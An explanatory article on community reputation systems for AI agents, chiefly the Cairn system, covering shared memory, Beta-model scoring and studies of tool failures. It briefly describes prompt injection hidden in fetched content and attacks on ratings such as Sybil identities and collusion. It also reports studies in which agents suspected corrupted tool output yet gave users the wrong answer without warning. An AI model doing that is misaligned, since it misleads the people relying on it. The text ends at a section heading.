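# Community reputation and shared memory for AI agents: rating tools and data sources, and withstanding lies and collusion

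## What is a community reputation system for AI agents?

A community reputation system for AI agents is a shared record in which agents report how well tools, data sources and services worked for them, so that other agents can check the reports before using the same ones. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it call tools, keep a memory and act over many steps. Agents that belong to different people and companies often depend on the same outside services, but each usually remembers only its own dealings with them. Pooling such experience is older than language models. Online auction sites, for example, have long let buyers and sellers rate each other.

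Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built one such system, Cairn, at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, and describe it in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). Any agent can read Cairn's scores over the web, but it needs a key to submit a rating.

### One agent, four dependencies

Suppose an agent is assembling a dataset of candidate superconducting materials, an example from Chard and colleagues. It queries a community materials API (an interface through which one program requests data or work from another), downloads preprint metadata from an aggregator, and calls a community-run unit-conversion tool. It also runs some generated analysis code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. The agent may never have used any of these before, though many other agents probably have.

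The agent faces a different decision at each step. The paper lists the hazards in general terms, but they are easy to match to the steps. With the materials API, the agent has to decide whether the numbers are correct and current, and whether the fields still mean what they used to. API formats change, and a call in the old format can fail silently. With the aggregator, the agent also has to decide whether the text is safe to read, because a downloaded abstract may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions to the agent disguised as content. The unit converter may no longer be maintained, and if it mixes up kelvin and degrees Celsius, every critical temperature in the dataset will be wrong.

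Unlike the other cases, generated code has never been run before, so nobody can have rated it. The agent has to judge the code itself or rely on the record of the sandbox service or the agent that wrote it.

Some vocabulary. A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as the converter. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections; the Model Context Protocol specification defines servers as services that "provide context and capabilities". A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. A registry is a public catalogue in which developers list what they have published. By Chard and colleagues' count, the marketplace SkillsMP and the official MCP Registry together list millions of skills and thousands of servers, and those servers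 offer tens of thousands of tools. A resource is anything an agent relies on and can rate: a data source, a tool or service, or another agent. (Cairn's paper uses the word "entity" for this, and the MCP specification uses "resource" more narrowly, for data that a server offers.)

### What agents remember, and who may write it

Chard and colleagues treat reputation as a kind of memory, and they sort agents' memory along two axes.

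One way to classify an agent's memory is by what the agent keeps, using categories from the psychology of human memory. Say the converter returns a wrong temperature. The raw trace of that call is episodic memory. If the agent concludes from this and similar calls that the converter is unreliable for temperatures, that judgement is semantic memory. If the agent then saves a workflow that does the conversion in its own code, that workflow is procedural memory.

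The other axis is who may write to the store. A single agent writes private memory, agents under one owner share organisational memory (such as a list of tools the team has vetted), and agents with no common owner write community memory. The same failed call could go into all three stores, which differ in how much the contributors trust each other. A false entry within a company is most likely a mistake, but in a community store it may be an attack. Chard and colleagues therefore require that any single observation in a community store have only a bounded effect, whether it is malicious or merely wrong.

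They propose pooling only some of what agents record. An agent's notes on how it organised its superconductor dataset are of little use to other agents, but a note that the converter is broken is worth sharing because the fault will also affect the next agent that calls it.

Four operations apply to memory of every kind and scope. In a reputation system, encoding means writing a rating, consolidation means merging ratings into a score, recall means finding the right record when an agent needs it, and forgetting means letting stale ratings lose their influence.

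### Check, use, rate

In the basic reputation system described in Jøsang's 2007 tutorial chapter, *Trust and Reputation Systems*, parties rate each other, typically after a transaction, and the system uses those ratings to derive a score for each party. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, judge such a system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions.

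Before the agent calls the unit converter, it sends Cairn the converter's identifier and receives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is neutral, along with a confidence that grows with the amount of recent evidence. If nobody has rated the converter, Cairn returns 0.5 with a confidence of zero, which the agent should read as "no signal" rather than "average". The agent can also ask for the individual ratings and their written explanations (rationales). If it knows the task but has no tool in mind, it can describe the task and get a ranked list of resources whose past rationales match the description.

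Then the agent calls the converter, or decides not to. Cairn takes no part in the call.

Afterwards the agent submits a rating on a scale set by a written rubric, from 1.0 for a flawless interaction down to 0.0 for a harmful one. It adds a weight for the strength of its evidence, which is 1.0 if it used the converter and 0.5 if it only inspected it. It may also describe the task, name what went wrong, explain its verdict and score the converter separately on seven dimensions. Five of these, accuracy, latency, cost, reliability and safety, would be familiar from older systems. Chard and colleagues added two for agents: how many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) the interaction consumed, and how much of the model's limited context window the tool takes up. Cairn appends each rating to a log and never overwrites an earlier one. The agent needn't write the rating itself.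 An add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends each tool call and an excerpt of its result to a small second model, which does the rating.

Pooling only works if ratings of the same thing are grouped together, which is harder than it sounds. Cairn counts two web addresses as one resource if they differ only in the number of a forum post and the order of the comments, because neither difference changes how the service behaves. It keeps individual records in PubMed, the database of biomedical literature, separate because each has its own content.

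Reputation systems assume that everyone would judge the same service the same way. Jøsang contrasts them with recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, which assume that tastes differ and group people who like the same things. People disagree about films, but nobody wants a file with a virus in it. When a reputation system includes matters of taste, differences between raters look like differences in reliability, and the score misleads. Agents' ratings probably fall somewhere in between. A wrong temperature is wrong for every caller, but a four-second delay matters to an agent with a user waiting and hardly at all to one that works overnight. Cairn's separate dimensions help with this, though its headline score is still a single number.

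### Reputation and trust

Reputation is what the community as a whole thinks of someone, and anyone can look it up. Trust is one party's own judgment, and that party may know something from experience that outweighs the public record. Jøsang illustrates the difference with two ordinary sentences: "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation."

Trust also depends on what is at stake. Jøsang gives the example of an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill, but would use it in a real fire if there were no other way out. Their estimate of the rope's reliability, which Jøsang calls "reliability trust", is the same in both cases, but they are more willing to depend on it in the real fire. He calls this willingness "decision trust".

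*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), makes a similar distinction for AI agents. It describes reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating party sets for each task. An agent with a high reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job.

A reputation system can't determine whom an agent should trust. A converter with a score of 0.8 may be good enough for a first rough screening of materials but far too unreliable for a dataset that other laboratories will build on. When an agent asks about a specific resource, Cairn returns the score and its confidence, however low, and the agent decides whether to use the resource.

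### What registries and signatures establish

A newcomer might expect the existing machinery of software security to have dealt with this already. It deals with a neighbouring problem.

The official MCP Registry lists each server's name, location and description, along with instructions for running the program. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry ties each name to a GitHub account or an internet domain, and only the owner of that account or domain can publish under it, so an agent can tell where a server comes from. The maintainers leave security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to the marketplaces that draw on the MCP Registry, and they suggest that those marketplaces could add community ratings. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't function, but they don't remove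 servers that are buggy, low-quality or have security vulnerabilities. This policy is reasonable for a catalogue, but it means that a listing is no evidence of quality.

For one kind of package, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires the publisher to supply a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The user's software recomputes the hash before installation, and a match shows that the file is intact. Code signing also links the file to the holder of a particular cryptographic key. A temperature converter that confuses kelvin with Celsius would still pass both checks, because neither tests whether its output is correct.

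Identity certificates, which rest on public key infrastructure, establish who operates a service, but people have taken them as proof of more than that. Jøsang recalls that online banks used to tell customers to look for the padlock in the corner of the browser as a sign of security, until criminals set up fake banking sites and the browser displayed the padlock for those too. Provenance records trace how a dataset or program was made, but they don't assess the quality of the steps.

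None of them shows how well a service performs, and it is hard to see how they could. A registry entry or signature is made at publication, but the service can degrade later. An operator can also change what runs behind an address without changing the address or the certificate. Only the people using a service see how well it performs.

Jøsang describes traditional, or "hard", security as protecting a system's owner from outsiders, by means such as passwords and access control. Someone who relies on an online service instead needs protection from the provider, who may be careless or deceitful without breaking any rule. For that he looks to "soft" security, in which a community observes its members' conduct and sanctions those who behave badly. Soft security still needs hard security, because if anyone could publish under the converter's name, users couldn't tell which converter the ratings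 described.

### From auctions to agents

eBay is the ancestor that everyone cites. Buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale, and eBay subtracted the negative ratings from the positive ones. Crude as this was, Hoffman and colleagues point to studies in which such systems helped buyers to avoid fraud and earned reputable sellers higher prices.

Researchers then applied the idea to peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella and KaZaA, where users downloaded files directly from one another and a file with the right song title might contain silence or noise. Many of these networks had no central operator to collect ratings, so participants had to gather them from each other. Hoffman and colleagues took many of their examples of attacks and defences from these networks. Cairn has gone back to the central model, in which one service holds all the ratings. This is simpler and easier to audit,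 but everyone has to trust whoever runs the service, and the scores are unavailable when it goes down.

Web services came next. These were programs that companies put online for other programs to call. The registries of that period recorded what providers claimed about their services but not how the services behaved, so researchers designed reputation systems to record that. According to Chard and colleagues, those systems remained prototypes because they lacked raters. They argue that agents solve this problem because they use services continuously and can write their own rationales as they go.

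This is plausible, but the paper asserts it in passing and offers no data on why the older systems stalled. Effort was also not the only obstacle. Jøsang observes that a rational participant has little reason to rate anything after the fact, because the benefit goes to others. On eBay, 60.7% of buyers and 51.7% of sellers still rated each other, and he suggests that politeness may explain it, but software agents don't have that motive. Cairn's add-on makes rating almost effortless, but somebody still has to install it. When the paper appeared, Cairn's live collection held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. The researchers had a language model write a much larger batch, 14,966 ratings of agents on the social platform Moltbook. Ratings are now easy to produce, but whether strangers will contribute many of them is still an open question.

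Nor will every contributor be honest. The main threats are these:

- Lying: a rater reports something other than what happened. Giving low ratings to resources that work well is called slander.
- Collusion: several raters act together, usually praising each other and slandering everyone else.
- Sybil identities: one party runs many accounts that pose as independent raters.
- Camouflage: a resource behaves well until it has earned a good record, and then behaves badly.

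Interest in reputation for agents has revived regardless. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a framework for agents that write software patches, review them and audit their security. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found problems with live use of ERC-8004, a standard for publishing agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and Sybil-style manipulation of ratings was widespread on all three blockchains studied. The standard's built-in summary function returns a plain average, so one extreme rating, or repeated ratings from a single account, can shift an agent's score.

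## Why is an agent's own memory not enough?

An agent that relies only on its own memory is safe from planted ratings and false identities, and nobody has to run a reputation service for it. Using reports from strangers therefore makes sense only if the agent's own memory lacks something important.

Chard and colleagues' argument assumes that other agents can use what one agent observes about a shared resource, but may not be able to use its notes on its own task. If that is right, agents that pool their observations of resources can check them against each other, cover more resources than one agent could alone, and have more recent information.

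Corroboration matters because an agent usually can't tell from one failed call what went wrong. The converter may be broken, but the agent may also have sent a malformed request or lost its network connection. If a dozen unrelated agents report the same error, the converter is almost certainly at fault. Coverage lets the agent learn about tools it has never called, which is nearly all of them. Even when the agent has used a tool itself, another agent has probably used it more recently.

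### A broken converter and a hundred callers

Suppose the converter breaks and stays broken, and one agent calls it every 30 days. The break could happen at any point between calls, so the agent discovers it an average of 15 days later, when its next call fails. The agent can then use its private memory to avoid a second failure, but that memory couldn't have helped it avoid the first.

Now suppose 100 agents each call the converter once every 30 days, at independent times. When N agents each call once in a period T, the k-th call after the converter breaks comes after kT/(N + 1) on average, so the first agent hits the fault after an average of 30/101 of a day, or about seven hours. If it reports the fault and the others check for reports before they call, the other 99 get a warning. If the agents have only private memories, all 100 hit the fault over the following month.

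This is the optimistic case. A single report may be false and shouldn't be enough to reject a tool, so the agents might wait for five. Some callers may not notice the fault, and some may never rate anything.

| Situation | Average time until the warning | Agents that have already hit the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One report is enough | 7 hours | 1 |
| Five reports needed | 1.5 days | 5 |
| Five needed, and a third of callers notice and report | 4.5 days | 15 |
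| Five needed, and only 10 of the 100 agents ever rate | 13.6 days | about 46 |

In the last row, the pool is hardly faster than the lone agent's own next call. How much pooling helps depends at least as much on participation as on the number of users.

Intermittent faults are even harder for a lone agent to detect. If the converter fails on one call in ten, an agent that calls it monthly has a 28% chance (0.9 to the power of 12) of seeing no failure in a year. Together, the 100 agents make 12 calls in under four days. But an agent that calls the converter a hundred times a day gathers plenty of evidence by itself. Pooling is most useful for tools and data sources that many agents use but each uses rarely.

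### How often do tools break?

The evidence on this is indirect, because it covers how recently servers were updated, not how often they fail. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) crawled six marketplaces over 14 days, collected 17,630 listings and discarded about half as placeholders, inactive forks or projects without executable code. Of the 8,060 servers that remained, 40.9% had received an update in the previous 90 days and 21.9% had received none for over a year. A unit converter can still be right after years without an update, and a server that wraps somebody else's API can break the day after its latest release.

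*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) looked at complaints instead. A language model sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 MCP server projects on GitHub and identified 14,829 failures. About 70% were explicit errors, which any caller would see. Where the model could tell how long a fault lasted, 91% were permanent, meaning they recur on every call until somebody fixes them. Pooling works best for permanent faults, because a fault that clears up by itself may be gone before anyone reads the report. But people tend to open GitHub issues about faults they can reproduce, so the sample leans towards permanent ones. It also counts only reports, and nobody knows how many successful calls there were for each one.

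Faults are more worrying when the agent gets no sign of them. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited scientific databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools. They call a failure silent when the call seems to succeed but the result is incomplete or distorted, without any warning to the agent. For example, an API might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and not indicate that any are missing. They had a language model search documentation and issue reports for likely faults, ran test queries for each, and checked the results by hand for 15 databases.

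Of 198 test cases, 91 were real failures. One API left the organism blank for a metabolic model even though the database's own website displayed it. The researchers traced 52 failures to the API and 25 to the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. Faults in either place will affect other callers who make the same request, which supports the premise that one agent's observations of such faults apply to other agents. The share of failures is a poor guide to how often tools fail in general, because the researchers tested where they already expected trouble.

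### Do agents notice by themselves?

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that executed code. They let each tool run normally, then altered the part of its output that mattered. For example, they changed a search result about Germany's chancellor to name Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office.

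The researchers measured how often the agent put the false content into its final answer (the adoption rate) and how often it did so on questions it answered correctly without the tool (the override rate). Overrides are the more serious failure, because an agent has to rely on its tools for questions it can't answer without them.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
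| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These averages are for plausible errors. When the search results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents still repeated it 12.6% of the time. Stronger models did only somewhat better. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted roughly half of the plausible errors and overrode between 33.3% and 40.0%.

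The agents sometimes seemed to notice that a result was corrupted. They often made extra calls afterward, and their written reasoning sometimes questioned the result or even contained the right answer. They still gave the user the wrong answer, rarely with a warning.

Iannillo and colleagues found much the same with broken tools as Yang and colleagues did with deceptive ones. They injected faults into tool calls in the proportions they had found on GitHub, and ran 25 tasks on three agent frameworks with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, for a total of 1,350 runs including repeats and fault-free controls. With faults, the average task-completion score given by a judge model fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 95.6% of the faulty runs with the smaller model and 91.1% with the larger, mostly carrying on and producing poor work. The larger model's score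 fell by at least as large a proportion as the smaller model's, so size gave no protection, at least between these two models.

Singh and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their audit, though they didn't count cases. Their agent usually told the user about a loud failure, such as an unavailable API, but often failed to mention a silent one.

Agents can't remember faults they don't notice, and unnoticed faults also make pooled ratings less reliable. If a temperature converter gives a wrong answer and two thirds of callers accept it and rate the call a success, the converter gets two good ratings for every bad one. Pooling still helps, because most of those callers would have only good private records of the converter, while its mixed public record at least gives them a reason to check.

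Yang and colleagues come close to testing whether agents would act on a community's warning. They labelled search results as "low" or "high" reliability. In every model they tested, the "low" label reduced the adoption of false content but did not eliminate it. Instructions to verify results worked better. The experiment shows that a warning can change an agent's behaviour, but the researchers assigned the labels themselves, and a working community would first have to produce the right warning.

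### What has shared experience gained so far?

Several groups have let agents learn from each other's work and measured whether the agents then did better. These agents shared know-how, such as a strategy for a kind of search or a mistake to avoid.

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distilled such lessons from agents' runs on other benchmarks. An agent first attempts a task. Helper agents then look up relevant lessons and suggest corrections, and the agent tries again. On 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires several steps and tools, GPT-4.1's score rose from 55.15% to 61.21%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, o3-mini's score rose from 23% to 31.67%.

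The baseline agents had only one attempt, so part of the gain may come from trying twice. A fairer comparison is with the same system without the lookup, which scored 57.58% on GAIA. Adding the shared lessons raised that score by 3.6 points, or six tasks. When Tang and colleagues supplied raw logs of past work instead of distilled lessons, the system scored 58.18%, one task better than with no lookup. This fits the claim that traces of an agent's own work transfer poorly, but a difference of six tasks is weak evidence, and these models are now well behind the frontier.

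Results with newer models are mixed. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a store of its own lessons and access to a shared store, and ranked lessons partly by how well other agents had done with them. On 301 GAIA tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48.17% without any memory and 52.16% with XferAgent. Five other memory systems, including Agent KB, scored below the agent with no memory, which suggests that badly chosen experience can be worse than none.

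Li and colleagues also switched off each store in turn. The agent scored 46.84% with only its own lessons and 50.83% with only the shared ones. They conclude that local experience contributes more, but the scores indicate the opposite, since accuracy fell by over five points without the shared store and by just over one without the local store. This would favor pooling lessons if the result were firmer. In a separate check on 45 tasks, the researchers changed two settings that turned out not to affect which lessons the agent received, and accuracy still moved by as much as 11 points. With that much variation between runs, a four-point gain is hard to rely on, even over 301 tasks. The gains elsewhere were of similar size, at four points on 274 simulated household tasks and two extra programs out of 60 on a coding test.

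*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most informative experiment for the coverage argument. Hu, Zhao and colleagues tested ShareMem, a system that pools lessons across users but keeps each user's preferences private, on recorded web-navigation tasks divided among 20 simulated users. When users had no experience of a website, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 points over private memory across the four models tested.

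Hu and colleagues then redistributed the same tasks so that users had more experience of the sites they would face. When about half of the relevant experience was already local, the gain from sharing shrank from 4.10 points to 1.30. When nearly all of it was local, the gain vanished (−0.13). Other people's experience helps an agent less when it already has more relevant experience of its own, which is broadly consistent with the converter arithmetic.

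They also found that unreliable sources do more harm when lessons are shared. When they replaced human demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts, step success fell by 5.90 points with sharing and by 1.53 without. The comparison isn't quite even, because the shared lessons usually came from the same website as the task and so influenced the agent more.

None of these experiments tests a community reputation system. Their agents pooled know-how for doing tasks, and the contributors were cooperating and had no motive to lie, whereas in Cairn strangers rate outside services. Cairn's three evaluations measure how well its scores hold up under simulated attack, whether a search finds the right tool, and whether a judge model can tell good agents from bad. They don't compare how many tasks agents complete with and without Cairn, which would directly test the case for pooling. A simple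 version of that test would use the same agents and tasks, include some faulty tools, and let half the agents read a shared record.

### Alternatives that don't need strangers

An agent can rate tools from its own experience. *AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a reliability score based on the agent's recent calls. A new tool starts at 1 and stays there until it has enough calls to judge. The score then falls if the recent success rate drops below a threshold, and falls further if the tool fails several times in a row. AnyAct multiplies each tool's search-ranking score by its reliability score, so a failing tool moves down the list. The reliability score never reaches zero, so a repaired tool can move back up.

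A private score is easy to keep, and no outsider can manipulate the ratings. But it counts a call as a success based on a status flag from the software that ran it, so a converter that returns the wrong temperature without an error keeps a perfect score. The method is also slow for rarely used tools. If it took five calls to end the trial period, an agent that calls a tool monthly would need five months. For a tool in daily use, though, a private score may be all an agent needs to catch an outage.

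Tests address silent errors more directly. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) presents OpenTools, a shared toolbox to which anyone can submit tools, test cases and failure reports. Human maintainers review each submission, and accepted failure reports become tests that they can rerun. A single test that 0 °C converts to 273.15 K would expose the faulty converter. Anyone could repeat that test, so, unlike ratings, it wouldn't depend on the honesty of the person who submitted it.

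Agents equipped with OpenTools scored about 5% to 22% higher, in relative terms, than the same agents with an older toolbox. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from testing, because the new toolbox held 42 tools and the old one 13. Maintainers also start the tests by hand, which is feasible for 42 tools but not for the tens of thousands on public servers. Some resources, such as a materials database that is supposed to change, have no fixed right answer to test against. Ratings would work well for these, alongside tests for anything with a known answer.

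An organisation can also keep its own shared store. If all 100 agents in the converter example belonged to one company, the company would get its warning in seven hours without letting anyone else write to the record. It could also find and correct a careless rater. ShareMem was designed with such a setting in mind, so its reported gains support organisational memory at least as well as community memory. A large company may learn little from strangers, except about tools that none of its own agents has tried. An individual with one agent has no such store.

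### A public commons in practice: Mozilla.ai's cq

Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, has tried to cover all of these scopes at once. In March 2026 it announced *cq*, which it likened to Stack Overflow, the site where programmers answer each other's questions. Before starting unfamiliar work, an agent searches cq for what others have learned. It might read that a payment service reports success even when it rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. If the agent discovers something new, it proposes an entry. Other agents confirm entries that work and flag outdated ones.

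An entry in cq is therefore a piece of advice, while Cairn's basic entry is a score with an optional explanation. Advice is more useful because the agent learns how to work around the fault, but it is also more dangerous to accept from strangers because the text may contain instructions that hijack the agent. The first version of cq stored entries on the user's own machine, let team members share them, and included a screen where people could review what agents proposed.

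Mozilla.ai later launched a hosted service, described in *cq exchange*, that gave users private storage and a public commons that any agent could search. At launch, only Mozilla.ai could add to the commons. It was still building private spaces for organisations and a process for outsiders to nominate entries. The company acknowledged that a global knowledge base can't stay relevant if only its own staff fill it, but it had yet to solve the hard problem of deciding which strangers' contributions to accept.

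### Privacy and differing needs

A rating reveals something about the rater. If a laboratory's agent rates a database of superconducting materials forty times in a week and describes its tasks, a competitor can guess what the laboratory is working on. Leaving out names won't help much if only three laboratories use that database. Looking up a score also shows the rating service's operator what the agent is about to use.

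An agent can leave the task description and the explanation out of a Cairn rating, but if a community always does so, its members can't search by task, because that search relies on the explanations. XferAgent removes the original task, the final answer and the full record of the work from a lesson before sharing it, and an agent looking for lessons doesn't share its task description. Li and colleagues say that this limits what leaks but offers no formal guarantee. An agent doing confidential work may do best to read the public record and write only to a private one, but if every agent did this, the public record would be empty.

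The other objection is that agents have different goals, so one agent's verdict may mislead another. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their system in which agents could also see other users' preferences, clearly labelled as someone else's. On a test of personal assistance, this version had lower average task success than ShareMem with all four models. On a coding test with Gemma 4, it scored 50.05 out of 100, compared with 57.63 for ShareMem and 56.91 for an agent that had only its own user's preferences and no shared lessons. When the researchers examined failed outputs, they found agents applying other users' preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to.

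Their remedy was to share facts about the task and keep facts about the user private. Ratings of tools only partly fit that division. A blank organism field ruins one agent's analysis but doesn't affect an agent that never reads the field. A service may also be slow for free accounts and fast for paying ones, so honest ratings from either group won't describe the service for everyone. An agent can't tell from a low score alone which of these situations it is in, but it usually can if an explanation names the missing field or the type of account.

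## How do ratings become a score?

Suppose 20 agents have called the unit converter and each has reported how it went. Before anyone else can use those reports, Cairn has to match them to the same resource, convert them to a common scale and combine them into a number. Cairn also gives ratings less weight as they age, but this only reduces the amount of evidence that enters the calculation.

### Matching ratings to a resource

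Cairn groups ratings by the resource's identifier, such as a web address, and ignores variations that don't affect how the resource behaves. Ignoring too few variations splits one converter's ratings into several records with few ratings each, while ignoring too many lets a resource inherit ratings it never earned. Inherited ratings have already caused trouble in online shops. Amazon lets sellers link products that differ only in something like colour or flavour as options on one page. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused The Bountiful Company, which sells vitamins and supplements, of using this feature to merge new products with different, well-established ones. Shoppers then saw more ratings, higher averages and "#1 Best Seller" badges on the new products. Fortune (2023) reported that the FTC cited internal emails setting out the strategy, and that Bountiful had to pay a fine.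 It was the FTC's first case of this kind.

The same question comes up every time software changes. Suppose version 2 of the converter has a new bug. If Cairn pools the ratings of both versions, version 1's good ratings hide the bug. If it keeps them separate, every release starts with no ratings. Chard and colleagues describe their approach to identifiers as simple and give no rule for versions.

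### Scores and weights

Cairn's rubric defines each level of the score, s, by observable behaviour, so that agents rate on the same scale and an average of their scores is meaningful. For example, content that tries to give instructions to the calling agent gets 0.0.

A rating based on use has a weight, w, of 1.0, and one based on inspection has a weight of 0.5. Cairn's arithmetic is based on *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which allows a rating to have any weight and suggests giving more to high-value transactions. Cairn caps the weight at 1 to limit how much any single rating can affect the score.

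Because weights add up, many low-weight ratings can outweigh a few high-weight ones and make the score misleading. Suppose ten agents read the converter's documentation, like it, and submit 0.9 at half weight. Three others call the converter, get wrong temperatures, and submit 0.0 at full weight. The inspections have a total weight of 5 and the calls have a total weight of 3, so the weighted average is 4.5/8, or 0.56. The converter scores slightly better than neutral even though every call failed.

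### The Beta model

The converter has an unknown success rate p, the share of calls it would get right in the long run. A Beta distribution is a curve over the possible values of p, from 0 to 1, that is higher where a value is more plausible. With no evidence, the curve is flat. Each success multiplies the curve's height at every point by p, each failure multiplies it by 1 − p, and rescaling then brings the area under the curve back to 1. After r successes and f failures, the height at p is therefore proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^f.

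Statisticians describe the curve by two numbers, α = r + 1 and β = f + 1, so the flat curve has α = β = 1. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β).

Jøsang and Ismail give the example of a process that has produced seven good outcomes and one bad one. The curve is about 13 times as high at p = 0.875 as at p = 0.5, because that record is about 13 times as probable. Here α is 8 and β is 2, so the mean is 8/10, or 0.8. The curve peaks at 0.875, so they are mistaken in calling 0.8 the most likely value. The mean is lower than the peak because the flat starting curve affects the mean in the same way as one extra success and one extra failure.

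The curve also shows how much doubt remains. After eight outcomes, about 2% of its area still lies below 0.5. With 70 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, the proportion of good outcomes would be the same, but the curve would be far narrower and its mean would be 0.866.

Satisfaction comes in degrees, so Jøsang and Ismail let one rating be partly good and partly bad. In Cairn, a rating with score s and weight w adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β, so a full-weight score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure. Ratings from different agents add up in the same way, in any order. Jøsang and Ismail point out that this assumes the ratings are independent. For example, nobody's evidence may count more than once. If five accounts pass on one agent's experience, the formulas count it five times.

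### Confidence and the composite score

From α and β, Cairn computes:

- Mean = α/(α + β)
- Effective evidence: n = (α − 1) + (β − 1), which is the total weight of the ratings
- Confidence: c = n/(n + k), where k is 3
- Composite score = c × mean + (1 − c) × 0.5

The constant k is the amount of evidence at which confidence reaches one half. With little evidence, most of the composite comes from the neutral 0.5. As evidence accumulates, more of the composite comes from the mean.

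If a new resource receives a single full-weight rating of zero, α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, so the mean is 1/3. Effective evidence is 1 and confidence is 1/4. The composite is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.458, so the lowest possible rating has moved the score down by about 0.04 from 0.5.

Suppose three agents inspect a new resource without using it, and all give it a perfect score. Each review adds 0.5 to α, which reaches 2.5. The mean is 2.5/3.5, or 0.714, and effective evidence is 1.5, so confidence is 0.33. The composite is about 0.571, only 0.07 higher than before the reviews.

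### Shrinking the evidence twice

Chard and colleagues describe the last formula as shrinkage towards the prior, but the mean has already shrunk once by then. To see the combined effect, let m be the weighted average of the ratings. Then α = 1 + nm and β = 1 + n(1 − m), which gives

mean − 0.5 = n(m − 0.5)/(n + 2).

The composite's distance from 0.5 is c times this distance, so

composite − 0.5 = n²(m − 0.5)/((n + 2)(n + k)).

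For a resource whose every rating is perfect, with k = 3, the formulas give these values:

| Effective evidence n | Mean | Confidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.542 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.57 | 0.690 |
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.87 | 0.895 |
| 160 | 0.994 | 0.98 | 0.985 |

With k = 3, Cairn's composite is equivalent to a plain average of the n real ratings and 5 + 6/n imaginary neutral ones. A single real rating is averaged with 11 imaginary ones, and 20 real ratings are averaged with 5.3. A standard Beta mean adds two imaginary ratings, however many real ones there are.

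This protects strongly against a lone hostile rater, but it also makes a good resource's score rise slowly and makes mistakes in matching identifiers more damaging. The converter gives 0.895 for twenty perfect ratings under one address, but if those ratings are spread evenly over four spellings of the address, it produces four records at 0.723 each.

A composite score is hard to interpret without its confidence. A resource with four perfect ratings scores 0.690, and a mediocre one that averages 0.7 over 160 ratings scores 0.694. An agent that accepts anything above 0.65 would treat them alike.

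An agent that knows k can undo the shrinkage by computing n = kc/(1 − c) and then solving the formula above for m. For the resource with three favourable inspections, a composite of 0.571 at confidence 1/3 gives n = 1.5 and an average rating of 1.0.

### Does the score match the true success rate?

Chard and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which some agents answered correctly with a fixed probability. They set k to 5 instead of the live system's 3. The final scores differed from these agents' true accuracy by 0.017 on average (mean absolute deviation). The researchers conclude that a composite estimates how often an agent succeeds, as well as ranking it.

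That can only be true with many ratings. If an agent's true accuracy is 0.9 and its ratings average exactly 0.9, the formula with k = 5 gives 0.791 at n = 20, which is 0.109 too low. The gap shrinks to 0.017 only when n reaches about 160.

Agents with accuracy closer to 0.5 need fewer ratings. At an accuracy of 0.7 the gap reaches 0.017 when n is about 77, and at 0.5 there is no gap, so a mix of accuracies could produce the reported average with less evidence. Chance can raise the number needed. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the average of 160 outcomes typically misses the true rate by about 0.019. The simulation's results are means over 100 repetitions, so if the researchers averaged the scores before measuring the deviation, most of that error cancels out. If they measured the deviation in each run, matching the reported average would take even more than 160 ratings per agent.

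So the 0.017 is believable for heavily rated agents, but it is a poor guide to Cairn's live scores, because the live tools and data sources average only 4.3 ratings each. With that few ratings, a tool that works 90% of the time would score about 0.66, even if every rating had full weight and none had faded. An agent that read this score as a success rate would expect one call in three to fail, when only one in ten does.

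The simulated ratings were also unusually easy to interpret, because honest raters gave 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.0 for a wrong one. Under the live rubric, a rater may mark down a correct answer for other faults, so even the unshrunk average can measure overall quality rather than how often answers are correct.

### Why "unrated" must differ from "average"

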